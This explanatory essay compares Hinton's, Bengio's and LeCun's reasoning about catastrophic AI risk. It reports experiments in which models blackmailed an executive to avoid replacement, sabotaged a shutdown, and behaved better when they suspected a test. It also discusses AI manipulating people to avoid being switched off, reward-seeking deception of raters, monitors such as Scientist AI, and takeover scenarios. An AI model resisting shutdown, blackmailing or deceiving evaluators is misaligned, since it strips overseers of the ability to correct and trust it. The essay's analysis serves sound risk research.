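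In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues tested the behavior in 16 models from several companies. They gave each model a harmless business goal and access to the email of a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model with another one and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of their 100 runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the firm's, the models almost never blackmailed him.

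These percentages don't measure how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately closed off nearly every other way for the model to reach its goal. The model may also have been continuing a story, since an affair that turns up in the inbox just before the shutdown looks like a plot device. One variant of the experiment is evidence against this. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was a test, it blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in about 7 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. Good test results are harder to trust if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Hinton calls this behavior the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests.

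Palisade Research, a nonprofit, ran a simpler test in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). A model worked through simple math problems and learned partway that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind reran the experiment for *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) and found that the models stopped resisting when told that the shutdown took priority over the problems.

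This fits Hinton's theory well in one respect. The models didn't seem attached to existing and blocked the shutdown because it got in the way of an assignment, which is how he says a subgoal should work. But one clear sentence stopped them, so people could easily raise *c* in these systems. The experiments don't show whether that will hold for more capable systems that pursue longer projects and notice when somebody is testing them.

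### Persuasion and control by the less intelligent

Hinton argues that a much smarter system would talk a person out of pressing its off switch, a safeguard often raised in reply to his warnings. It could learn manipulation from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote", as he said in a 2023 talk reported in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, and it wouldn't need to act physically. He gave the example of a skilled manipulator who gets a crowd to storm a building in Washington without going there himself. He has also said that AI could manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a child, according to Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity*.

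The attack on the Capitol in January 2021 is a weak example for Hinton's claim that an AI could talk people out of turning it off. The crowd had trusted Donald Trump for years before he addressed it, and Congress still certified the election within a day. A laboratory could also leave the shutdown decision to several people who never talk to the system. Hinton's point is stronger if it doesn't depend on persuasion. If hospitals and payrolls depended on a system, people would have their own reasons to leave it running, and a system that hid its intentions would give them no reason to turn it off.

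Hinton made the underlying, more general argument in the June 2026 interview, when he asked the host, Alex Kantrowitz, how many cases he knew of in which a much less smart thing controls a much smarter one. Kantrowitz said zero, according to Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. Hinton likes to illustrate the point with animals. In October 2026, he told an audience in Tenerife that people think they are more intelligent than chickens and give chickens no rights.

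Humans dominate chickens, cattle and nearly every other animal, but these examples aren't independent, because they all involve one species on one planet. Its success may owe as much to hands, language and cooperation as to individual intelligence. People also choose the data and rewards that shape an AI system, which doesn't guarantee control but is an advantage no dominated animal had. LeCun objects that a drive to dominate isn't part of intelligence. Hinton can still argue that much smarter beings usually get their way when interests conflict, and nobody has offered a good counterexample. It is therefore very important whether the interests of AI systems and people will conflict.

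Hinton also compares today's AI with a cute tiger cub, whose owner should worry about what will happen when it grows up. A grown tiger can kill its owner despite being less intelligent, so the comparison is about raising something that will become powerful without knowing what it will want. In the Queen's University lecture he added that a lion might be safer because lions are social.

### Competition between AI systems

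Hinton thinks competition would favor AI systems that were interested in power, even if most were not. In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024, as recounted by Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, he described superintelligences competing for resources. The one that grabs the most becomes the smartest, so the most aggressive systems win. This weakens the comfort he had drawn from the fact that digital minds didn't evolve, since competition would start them evolving.

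Selection favors traits that help a variant multiply. Companies and their customers now decide which AI models run on more computers, and they mostly reward usefulness and obedience, much as dog breeders did. Hinton's scenario requires systems that can obtain computing power for themselves, or owners who let them do so because rival owners do. Hinton also blames the owners. According to El HuffPost's report of his remarks in 2026, he expects the companies' race for intelligence to produce beings that "won't be kind to us", because a being consists of much more than intelligence and nobody works on the rest.

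### AI as a mother

Since August 2025 Hinton has proposed building AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said in Las Vegas, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. He says we can't get rid of AI because it offers too many benefits, and we can't keep it submissive because it will be smarter than us. The only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". A mother can't bear to hear her baby cry, so the baby gets what it needs.

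A superintelligence could presumably rewrite its own code, so Hinton has to explain why it wouldn't delete its maternal instinct. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports the explanation he gave in Tenerife. A mother whose child cries at night may wish she could sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. Hinton argues that an AI that really cared about people would keep caring for the same reason. He also wants the caring systems to protect people from rogue ones, which people couldn't restrain on their own.

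Harrison Dupré objects that science doesn't support the idea of a maternal instinct that switches on at birth. Many women don't bond with their babies immediately and often learn the attachment over time. Hinton cares less about the history of the idea than about whether some mechanism makes capable adults put helpless children first, and one clearly does. He has mentioned social pressure as part of it. But if the care comes from hormones, months of contact and other people's expectations, knowing that mothers have it is little help in producing it in a neural network. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method for doing so.

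Mind Revolution uses Hinton's own theory to argue against him. It holds that an AI would arrive at self-preservation by reasoning, whereas people would have to train it to care, so self-preservation would take priority whenever the two conflicted.

But the logic of subgoals supports Hinton here, because a subgoal matters only as a means to another goal. If an AI wants to survive only because survival helps it look after people, it has no reason to save itself by harming them. The objection works only if the AI also has other goals, which is likely in a system that companies train to do many kinds of work.

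Hinton's argument from the sleepless mother is that an AI that cares about people wouldn't want anyone to remove that care. By the same reasoning, an AI whose care is slightly wrong wouldn't want anyone to correct it. For instance, an AI that cared about people's safety but not their freedom could use all its intelligence to defend that preference. Developers might have to get the instinct right before the system became too capable to change, and because of the Volkswagen effect, they might not be able to tell whether they had.

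If Hinton's proposal worked, AI would care for humans as a mother cares for her baby, and humans would influence the AI but not be in charge. According to BetaKit, one of his slides said that the AI should want humans to realize "their full but rather limited potential". People would be alive and well cared for but would have permanently lost control of their future, which is a catastrophe in the sense used here. Hinton calls this "the only good outcome". His estimates of AI takeover must therefore either exclude takeovers by a kind AI or include an outcome he recommends.

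He calls the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", and it seems to have made him a little more optimistic. In Toronto in 2026 he said that he "optimistically" put the risk of extinction below 15 percent, and he told Kantrowitz that he was more hopeful than a year or two earlier. But that October he still said that humanity would be "toast" unless AI came to care about people, and he sees almost no resources going into the work. So he is optimistic that a solution exists, but much less so that companies will look for it in time. His idea also differs from that of his old colleague Bengio, who wants to build systems that predict and advise but never act on their own, and that would therefore have no use for control.

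## Yoshua Bengio's chain of conditions and his turn away from a single number

Hinton has never shown how he gets from his reasons to his number. Bengio tried to make that connection in June 2023 with his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a dialogue between someone who sees no need to worry and someone who does. He wrote it partly in the hope that somebody would talk him out of his fears. Before the dialogue, he asks readers to estimate the probabilities of four better-defined events that could together lead to a catastrophe, rather than the probability of catastrophe itself, and then to estimate them again after reading the arguments.

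### Four statements and a formula

Bengio calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. Slightly shortened, his four statements are:

- A: Within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: If A is true, someone on Earth will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
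- C: If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of self-preservation.
- D: Even if A happens, and then B or C, existing defensive measures will protect us from catastrophe.

All four assume that society makes no relevant structural or regulatory change.

A is easy to misread because it concerns know-how and price. Someone could be sure that one giant company will own a superhuman AI by 2033 and still think A unlikely, because nobody smaller could afford one. The price matters because B and C are about what "someone on Earth" will do, and the more people can afford the system, the likelier it is that one of them does something terrible with it.

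Deliberate misuse (B) and misalignment (C) are separate ways of getting into trouble, so the formula needs the chance that at least one of them happens. If they are independent, the chance that neither happens is (1 − PB) × (1 − PC), and the chance of at least one is whatever remains. Bengio multiplies this by the chance that the technology exists and by the chance that the defences fail:

risk = PA × [1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)] × (1 − PD)

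Suppose a reader gives 80 percent to A, 50 percent to deliberate misuse, 30 percent to misalignment and 70 percent to the defences holding. The chance of neither misuse nor misalignment is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 percent, which leaves 65 percent for at least one. The risk is then 0.8 × 0.65 × 0.3, or about 16 percent. These inputs are illustrative and don't come from Bengio.

He also advises people who are unsure of the four probabilities to average the whole product over a range of values, such as many experts' answers. This can give a different result from averaging each probability first. Suppose one expert gives A 80 percent and the defences a 40 percent chance of working, another gives A 20 percent and the defences 80 percent, and both put the chance of misuse or misalignment at 65 percent. Averaging their answers first gives 50 percent for A and 60 percent for the defences, and so a risk of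 13 percent. Calculating each expert's risk first gives 31 and 3 percent, which average 17 percent. Someone who expects superhuman AI soon may well expect weak defences for the same reason, and averaging each answer separately loses that connection.

### Which assumptions matter most

The example is easy to vary, which shows how much each assumption contributes to the 16 percent.

| Change to the example | Resulting risk |
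|---|---|
| No change | 15.6% |
| Misalignment happens only where deliberate misuse also happens | 12.0% |
| Misuse and misalignment never happen together | 19.2% |
| Defences hold with 90% probability | 5.2% |
| Defences hold with 50% probability | 26.0% |
| Regulation cuts misuse and misalignment to 10% each | 4.6% |

Whether misuse and misalignment are independent matters fairly little, because the risk stays between 12 and 19 percent however they are related. The two probably go together to some extent, since cheap and widely available systems would encourage both, so the risk for these inputs is likely to be a little under 16 percent.

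The estimate for the defences matters far more and is the hardest to make, because one number has to cover every attempt. Suppose a hundred groups try something catastrophic, and the defences have a 99 percent chance of stopping each of them. The chance of stopping all hundred is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so a reader who pictures a single attack and answers "99 percent" badly understates the danger. However, the statement covers only *existing* defences. People would presumably improve them as AI improved, and Bengio expects safe AI systems to help detect pathogens and cyberattacks.

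Bengio's result is a conditional probability. It assumes that regulation doesn't change, so it forecasts what happens if society ignores the warning. He writes that restricting access to superhuman AI by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost as much. His arithmetic is right. If there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of many people causes trouble, and each is equally likely to, cutting their number to a thousandth would lower the chance to about 0.1 percent. But this holds only if the people who keep access are no more dangerous than those who lose it. That is plausible for criminals but less so for misalignment, because the leading laboratories, which are building the most autonomous systems, would keep their access.

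The chain also omits the risk from a superhuman AI that only governments can afford, and from a less capable system skilled at manipulation or hacking, which Bengio says elsewhere in the FAQ could be catastrophic. Its ten-year limit applies only to the arrival of the technology, so a disaster in year 25 could still count. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on how uncertainty about the inputs affects such forecasts, Bates warns that its most radical results hold only under quite specific structural assumptions. The warning also applies to Bengio's poll, because even if experts answered his four questions perfectly, the result would leave out disasters that happen in other ways.

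### Where the 20 percent comes from

Three weeks after the FAQ appeared, Bengio told ABC News in Australia, "I got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic," a figure that newspapers and campaigners have repeated since. The broadcaster listed his inputs as a 50 percent chance that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade, a chance of more than 50 percent that AI or humans then turn the technology against humanity at scale, and "maybe 50 per cent" that people could hold off the attacks.

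These inputs follow the steps of the chain, with misuse and misalignment merged into one. If the merged step has a probability of exactly 50 percent, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. For the product to reach 20 percent, that step must be 80 percent, which is compatible with "more than 50". He may also have averaged over ranges, as the FAQ recommends. Either way, his figure is easier to examine than Hinton's because readers can replace an input they disagree with. For example, someone who thinks the defences are 90 percent reliable would get 4 percent instead of 20.

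In the FAQ, Bengio counts outcomes as "catastrophic" if human rights and democracy are severely hurt, even if most people survive. He had worked for years on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, and in an interview with Obsolete he said that choosing between that work and concern about extinction was a false choice. In September 2026, he told AFP that the destruction of humanity was "an extreme" and that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. So his 20 percent covers more than extinction. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* lists it among estimates of "human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes", where a reader could easily mistake it for a forecast that everybody dies. His figure for extinction alone must be lower, but he hasn't said by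 how much.

Bengio doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate. In interviews he mentions smaller numbers, 0.1 and 1 percent, but as thresholds for how much risk people should tolerate, so lists that give 1 percent as his estimate are wrong.

### What ChatGPT changed

Bengio had known the arguments about losing control of AI for more than a decade. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said he had read some of the safety literature, including a book by Stuart Russell in 2019. One of his students, David Krueger, also exposed him to the subject. But he was working on making AI smarter, and, he said, "you want to feel good about your work". He says he hid behind the belief that the danger was very far off and that people would enjoy the benefits of AI long before it came.

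ChatGPT made it hard for Bengio to keep that belief. TIME's 2023 profile *Yoshua Bengio* calls his reaction "visceral" and says he took all winter and much of the spring to begin to adjust. In the FAQ he reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 shortened his forecast for superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years, where the second range is a 95 percent confidence interval.

This shift can account for nearly all of the change in his view of the coming decade, without any new argument about why machines might become dangerous. If the older range was also a 95 percent interval, it implied at most about a 2.5 percent chance of superhuman AI within 20 years, let alone ten. In 2023 he told ABC News there was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within ten years. The other inputs behind his 20 percent estimate multiply to about 0.4, so under the older forecast, the risk from AI built in the next ten years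 would have been 1 percent or less.

For the older forecast, the same arithmetic gives a risk of nearly 40 percent over the century. Decades of preparation would presumably have improved the defences, so the real figure should be lower, but still not negligible. That fits his harsh judgment of his earlier attitude, which he calls "motivated reasoning" in an open letter to researchers in the online publication Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He says there that he had assumed other people would find the fixes in time.

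Bengio told Wiblin that love for his children finally moved him to act, because reason alone is usually too weak to overcome an emotion that makes people look away. He suspects that similar feelings influence colleagues who still disagree. That love explains why he changed his work, but his evidence about AI was what ChatGPT could do and his failure to find reassurance. He asked people who thought things would be fine to explain why, and the FAQ answers more than twenty of the objections he collected. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he denies ever telling the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work, as a May 2023 headline claimed.

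### Why 1 percent is too much

Bengio's case for action no longer depends on the 20 percent. He told ABC News that even a 0.1 percent chance of doom would worry him enough to spend the rest of his life trying to prevent it. In October 2025 he said that extinction, or the destruction of democracies, would be so bad that a 1 percent chance is "not acceptable" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). A year later, in the letter in Transformer, he wrote, "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable."

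These are three different claims. A scientist can reasonably change careers over a risk of one in a thousand, since he gives up only his own time. A society that refuses a technology over a 1 percent risk also gives up any benefits it would have brought, and a society that accepts no risk at all could hardly do anything.

The reasoning behind the 1 percent is that people should multiply the probability of a loss by its size. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives, roughly the death toll of the Second World War, and a 0.1 percent chance amounts to eight million. Neither figure includes people who would never be born. Ordinary safety standards are also strict, and Axios remarks that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk from a drug or a nuclear reactor. On this reasoning it matters little whether Hinton,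 Bengio or a colleague at 2 percent is right, because all their estimates are far above the level at which people should act.

But the size of the risk doesn't settle what people should do. They also need to know how much a measure would reduce the risk and what harm it would do. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 percent, and advanced AI would one day prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, so that each year of delay would lead to six million more deaths. A year's delay that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation and be well worth it. If it lowered the chance by only 0.05 points, it would save four million lives in expectation, fewer than the six million lost.

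Critics can also object that the principle would forbid too much. Nobody can prove that particle accelerators, virus research or many other new technologies have zero chance of causing a catastrophe. The principle would even forbid some precautions against AI catastrophe. In the FAQ, Bengio's sceptical questioner worries that fear of extinction could help authoritarian governments put everybody under constant AI surveillance. Bengio agrees that this must not happen, and his own definition of catastrophe includes the ruin of democracy. A principle that accepts no level of such risk would therefore rule out both building AI and forcibly preventing people from building it.

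The sentence in the letter can't be right if taken literally, and Bengio doesn't follow it himself, since he is trying to build very capable AI with a *vanishingly small* chance of harm. He puts it better in the FAQ, where he distinguishes an unlikely scenario from one that is broadly plausible but uncertain in its details, and says that the right response to the second kind is to work out the details. He also wants people to weigh the pros and cons of each preventive measure. His example of recklessness is the Trinity test of 1945, when physicists exploded the first atomic bomb although they were not entirely certain that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. They could have waited for better calculations with only modest downsides.

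This precautionary argument still needs at least a rough probability. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and the good that AI could do in medicine might easily outweigh it. Like Hinton's bus comparison, the argument doesn't answer LeCun, and anyone who wants to persuade him has to go back to the reasons behind the probability.

### Intelligence joined to goals

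Bengio's central concern is that companies are combining intelligence with goals and the ability to act. A system that knows a great deal isn't dangerous on its own. In the FAQ, he calls an AI "superdangerous" if it is superhuman and would pose a significant threat if it had goals whose execution could be catastrophic. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he complained that companies were moving from tools to agents that act in the world, without the equivalent of a steering wheel or a brake (Sharma, 2026, *Godfather of AI Yoshua Bengio warns that AI 'could become' a weapon*).

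Hinton's account of subgoals begins with an agent that already has a task. Bengio starts earlier, with how training instils goals that nobody chose, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post he wrote in September 2026 after a summer of incidents with AI agents. Companies first train a model to imitate human writing. The people who wrote that text had goals, including staying alive and controlling their circumstances, so a model that imitates their writing also reproduces traces of those goals.

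Bengio distinguishes three uses of reinforcement learning, the next stage of training. Companies reward a model for reasoning its way to answers they can check, for completing tasks with software tools, and for behaving in ways human raters approve of. The last reward is the vaguest, since a model can win approval by flattering or deceiving the raters as well as by being helpful. After training, the rewards stop, but the system keeps behaving as if they were still coming. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that serve their goals, so Bengio infers that misbehavior could become more severe as capabilities grow. He stresses that words such as "seek" are shorthand for this mechanism, as when people say a plant seeks sunlight, and that his argument does not require an AI to have experiences.

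Bengio's inference depends on the unwanted goals surviving the companies' attempts to remove them. Better search also makes a model better at achieving the goals developers want, and the raters may improve as well. He thinks the unwanted goals will survive, because a model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test ends. He calls the companies' approach a game of cat and mouse.

### Scientist AI

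Bengio's alternative is to build AI without goals. He suggested this in the FAQ in 2023, writing that he was quite confident people could build superhuman oracles, systems that only answer questions, if they were willing to give up AI agency. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop the idea under the name Scientist AI.

In Wiblin's summary, Scientist AI would learn to assign probabilities to ordinary-language statements about the world rather than predict the next words of a text. It would also give a measure of its confidence in each answer. Its training text would be mostly the same as a next-word predictor's, but with labels that separate facts, such as mathematical proofs, program outputs and scientific measurements, from reports of what somebody said. The model would learn to explain why people say what they say. If many people write that the Earth is flat,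 the best explanation is that they hold a false belief.

Suppose a model that follows Bayes' rule starts with a 10 percent belief that a certain pill cures colds, and then reads a seller's advertisement that it does. A seller would publish this with a probability of, say, 95 percent if the pill worked and 90 percent if it didn't, so the advertisement multiplies the odds by only 1.06 and raises the belief to 10.5 percent. A careful trial that would succeed 80 percent of the time if the pill worked, and 5 percent of the time otherwise, multiplies the odds by 16 and raises the belief to 64 percent. A model that only imitates text might instead repeat the advertisement because there are so many like it.

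LawZero would first use Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the company would block the action if the probability was too high. The predictor needs no goals for this, just as a weather model needs none to forecast rain. Bengio argues that Scientist AI would be a better monitor than today's language models, which might deceive their overseers.

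But companies and customers want agents, and Bengio now believes he can build one from the predictor. The agent would estimate the probability that a given action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose its actions based on those estimates. He says the mathematics that makes the predictor safe can be extended to such an agent.

This is harder to accept, because a system that selects actions to achieve a goal has a goal. In the FAQ, Bengio warned that people could write a simple wrapper around a safe oracle and get a dangerous agent. The new agent differs by including a safety goal, so its safety depends on how well somebody defines that goal and how accurately the predictor judges whether actions meet it. Choosing the best of a huge number of possible actions makes small errors worse, because the search tends to pick actions whose safety the predictor overestimates. Bengio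 cites a version of this problem, Goodhart's law, in the FAQ to argue against the idea that giving an AI the right reward is enough.

When Wiblin spoke to him, Bengio had not yet published the mathematics. He described conditions under which the AI would be extremely unlikely to do something bad of its own accord, but it is still unclear whether a real network trained on real data would meet them. LawZero plans to test this by training small models from scratch and comparing them with ordinary models of the same size. It also wants to retrain existing models to behave more like Scientist AI, which would be quicker but would lose the guarantees.

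### Whether it would come in time

The work has made Bengio more hopeful about avoiding unintended loss of control. He told Wiblin that eight months of mathematics had given him a path to doing so. He now thinks it is probably *more* likely that a small group will use AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship. Six months later, in the letter in Transformer, he said he was more confident than ever of finding a way to keep AI under human control.

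The chain of conditions shows why this doesn't make him an optimist overall. Scientist AI is mainly a remedy for misalignment. In the worked example, a perfect remedy that everyone adopted would cut misalignment from 30 percent to zero but total risk only from 16 to 12 percent, because deliberate misuse would remain. Bengio says that someone could remove the guardrail or tell an AI to fend for itself. He wants countries to agree to build advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another. In the letter he doubts that enough regulation will come in time. CBS News quoted the pessimistic half of his message in a November 2026 headline, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

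Critics reply that Scientist AI may not come in time either. Wiblin reports their concerns that the approach might be less sound in practice than in theory, and that the leading companies are advancing so fast and spending so much that LawZero may never catch up. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026, and Canada and Germany added 300 million Canadian dollars in September, but a model that could compete with the best would cost billions.

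A reader who commented on the interview objects that a predictor would lose to a system that acts. The reader argues that an AI that tells soldiers where to aim would be at a disadvantage against one that fires the gun itself, as would an AI that advises a business against a firm run entirely by AI. The agent version is supposed to remove this disadvantage, but the reader doubts that it can without the reinforcement learning that Bengio wants to avoid.

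Commenters on the interview also discussed what would happen if Scientist AI works. One hopes that people could ask it how likely a plan for building superintelligence is to end in disaster, and that they would stop if it answered 88.5 percent. Another expects that only a few sensible people would stop, while many would never ask and others would go ahead for fear that someone more reckless would get there first.

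Bengio accepts that there is no guarantee. He told Wiblin that it would be irrational not to try, since he sees no better path, and foolish to rely only on the companies' approach. This is a good reason to fund LawZero, but it doesn't speed up the work. He expected the main engineering effort to take place over the next year or two, and in October 2025 he had said that major risks could appear within five to ten years, or sooner. His most urgent request to the companies is therefore that they not design the next generation with AI systems they can't trust.

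## Yann LeCun's case for a risk near zero

Yann LeCun expects engineers to hold back from building unsafe AI without being urged to, while Bengio pleads with companies not to rely on AI systems they can't trust. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quotes LeCun telling reporters in Paris that June, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." At the same event he conceded that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. He considers the risk low because he thinks people will build superintelligence gradually, in a form they can control, and will notice in time if something goes wrong.

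### A comparison that became a percentage

LeCun describes the danger through comparisons and dismissals, and other people have supplied the numerical probabilities. Mogg reports in *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown* that LeCun told the BBC in Paris that the idea of a superintelligent AI escaping human control was "just preposterously ridiculous" and "not the way anything works in the world". In 2024 he told an interviewer that the threat was "complete B.S.", as PC Gamer reported.

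LeCun's estimate is usually reported as "below 0.01 percent", but he doesn't seem to have given that percentage himself. In April 2024 TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gave his estimate as "<0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". The article doesn't quote LeCun and refers readers to a list of estimates without naming its publisher. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the race to build advanced AI, keeps a similar list, *List of p(doom) values*, where the note beside LeCun's name also mentions an asteroid. Most likely somebody converted his asteroid comparison into a number, and others copied it.

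The conversion to 0.01 percent is poor. An asteroid like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance in any one century is about one in a million, or 0.0001 percent, which is a hundred times lower.

His comparison with a nuclear holocaust, which Axios quoted in September 2026, is much looser. A person who gives all-out nuclear war a 5 percent chance this century could call AI catastrophe "a lot less likely" and mean 0.5 percent, which is 5,000 times the asteroid figure. The looser comparison doesn't mean that LeCun has become more worried. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), published on 1 October, he says he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that AI taking over the world is just science fiction, according to *얀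 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

LeCun sets no time limit in any of these remarks. But he dismisses both extinction and takeover, so he and Hinton disagree about the same event. His figure is not low merely because it leaves out outcomes in which humans survive but lose power.

### What language models lack

LeCun is best known today for saying that large language models are a dead end. According to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he regards the craze for them as a misdirected fad. At Davos in January 2026, he said that they would never achieve humanlike intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a weaker claim there, that today's systems are "nowhere near" it. In an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun said that "AI sucks" because systems that manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart, according to the university's *In lecture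 at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a talk by LeCun, lists four abilities that he thinks language models lack: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. The first requires a world model, an internal means of predicting what the surroundings will do next and what one's own actions will cause. A child who has watched a few cups fall can picture what will happen to the next one and move it back from the edge. LeCun thinks the many sentences a language model has read about falling cups are a poor substitute. Language models lack persistent memory because their weights stay fixed after training, so a model doesn't learn from a conversation unless someone stores the text and feeds it back in.

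He also objects that a language model uses a fixed amount of computation on a response, however hard the question is. The objection applies less well to newer models, which write out long stretches of intermediate reasoning before they answer and so use more computation on harder problems. LeCun can reply that a longer text is still not a plan checked against a model of the world.

Even if LeCun's criticism of language models is entirely right, it shows only that the leading companies are taking the wrong approach. Others could still build human-level AI, and LeCun expects somebody to. In the talk that Digital Watch summarizes, he was optimistic that it could come within five to ten years, probably through other designs. *Munk AI debate*, an essay on a 2023 public debate in which he and Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, makes the same point. LeCun believes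 his own research program could reach human-level AI, so his criticism of language models affects when the danger might come more than whether it will.

For example, a scientist might think that language models have no chance of becoming superintelligent, that other designs have a 50 percent chance of doing so within ten years, and, like Hinton, that superintelligence would bring a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The scientist's overall risk estimate for the period would be 7.5 percent. That estimate could come close to zero only if the 15 percent fell, and the limits of language models have no bearing on that figure.

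The abilities missing from current AI may even count against LeCun's argument. Hinton and Bengio worry about systems that pursue goals by planning ahead. If today's models are fairly harmless because they plan badly, a researcher who gives machines good planning and lasting memory is removing a safeguard. Hardly anybody disputes LeCun's remark in Seoul that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, also concluded that today's systems couldn't cause such a loss of control, as Axios notes.

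### No sudden jump

In Seoul LeCun also argued that a takeover is impossible because AI evolves gradually in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule over people. On Twitter in 2023, he had called a "hard takeoff" utterly impossible. In a hard takeoff, an AI improves its own design so quickly that it goes from human ability to far beyond it within days or hours.

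Many people who fear AI also doubt that a takeoff could happen within hours, since better AI needs chips, electricity and experiments that take time. But gradual progress can still be fast. A system that improves by 15 percent a month is about five times better after one year and almost thirty times better after two. LeCun said in Seoul that today's AI only reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development. AI researchers use these skills most, so if AI ever speeds up its own development, it will probably start there.

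Slow progress helps only if people notice the danger and stop, and LeCun is confident that they will. An advanced AI will "run on a data center somewhere with an off switch", he said in Paris. In 2023 he wrote that, at worst, nobody would find a way to make such systems safe and so nobody would deploy them. He thus accepts that AI might turn out to be unsafe, but predicts that everyone who could build it will behave sensibly. If ten companies or governments could build such a system, and each independently had a 95 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent.

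Noticing a problem may also be hard because of the Volkswagen effect, and people who have slowly come to depend on a system may not want to switch it off, even if nobody was reckless.

LeCun has a better argument than the off switch for trusting human institutions to control AI. In the spring of 2023 he told Eliezer Yudkowsky on Twitter that society already uses laws to control corporations, which have superhuman abilities. Yudkowsky replied that people's abilities don't combine very well, and he wasn't sure that all of Meta's employees together surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann in every respect. Chess offers him some support, since in 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who voted on their moves with the help of strong advisers. But in building cars or running a bank, ten thousand workers can do far more than one.

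Historical examples don't settle the matter in LeCun's favor either. The East India Company began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India with its own army. The British government took over from it in 1858, about a century after the company conquered Bengal. This is evidence that states can bring a powerful organization back under control, but that they can take a very long time to do so.

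### The drive to dominate

Asked in Paris whether AI would take over, LeCun said, "This is a projection of human nature on machines." He had made this argument in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. Animals that wanted to survive left more offspring, and in social species such as ours, dominating others was often an advantage. Machines have no such history, so they can become more intelligent without wanting power. LeCun often cites orangutans, which are very clever but live mostly alone and have little interest in dominating one another. He also observes that the smartest humans are seldom in charge.

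LeCun's point about orangutans is a fair correction to the idea that intelligence brings ambition with it. His point about clever humans is weaker, because the differences in intelligence between people are small. The fact that physicists don't run the country is little evidence that humans could govern something that surpassed them in intelligence as much as they surpass orangutans. Hinton agrees that machines didn't inherit an instinct for power, but he expects them to seek control as a subgoal because it helps with other aims.

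Stuart Russell put this objection to LeCun in an October 2019 Facebook discussion that included Bengio. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose a person nearby has a 1 percent chance of switching the robot off before it is done, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. Pressing the button raises the robot's chance of success from 99 to 100 percent, assuming nothing else goes wrong. A robot that maximizes its reward will therefore press it, even without hatred or a survival instinct. Russell regarded this as simple mathematics that no argument about evolution can refute.

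LeCun didn't dispute the mathematics, but he replied that nobody competent would give a powerful machine such a bare objective. Designers, he said, would include safeguard terms and keep the ability to add more when the machine behaved badly in ways they hadn't foreseen. He argued that humans work the same way, since upbringing and law supplement the drives evolution gave them.

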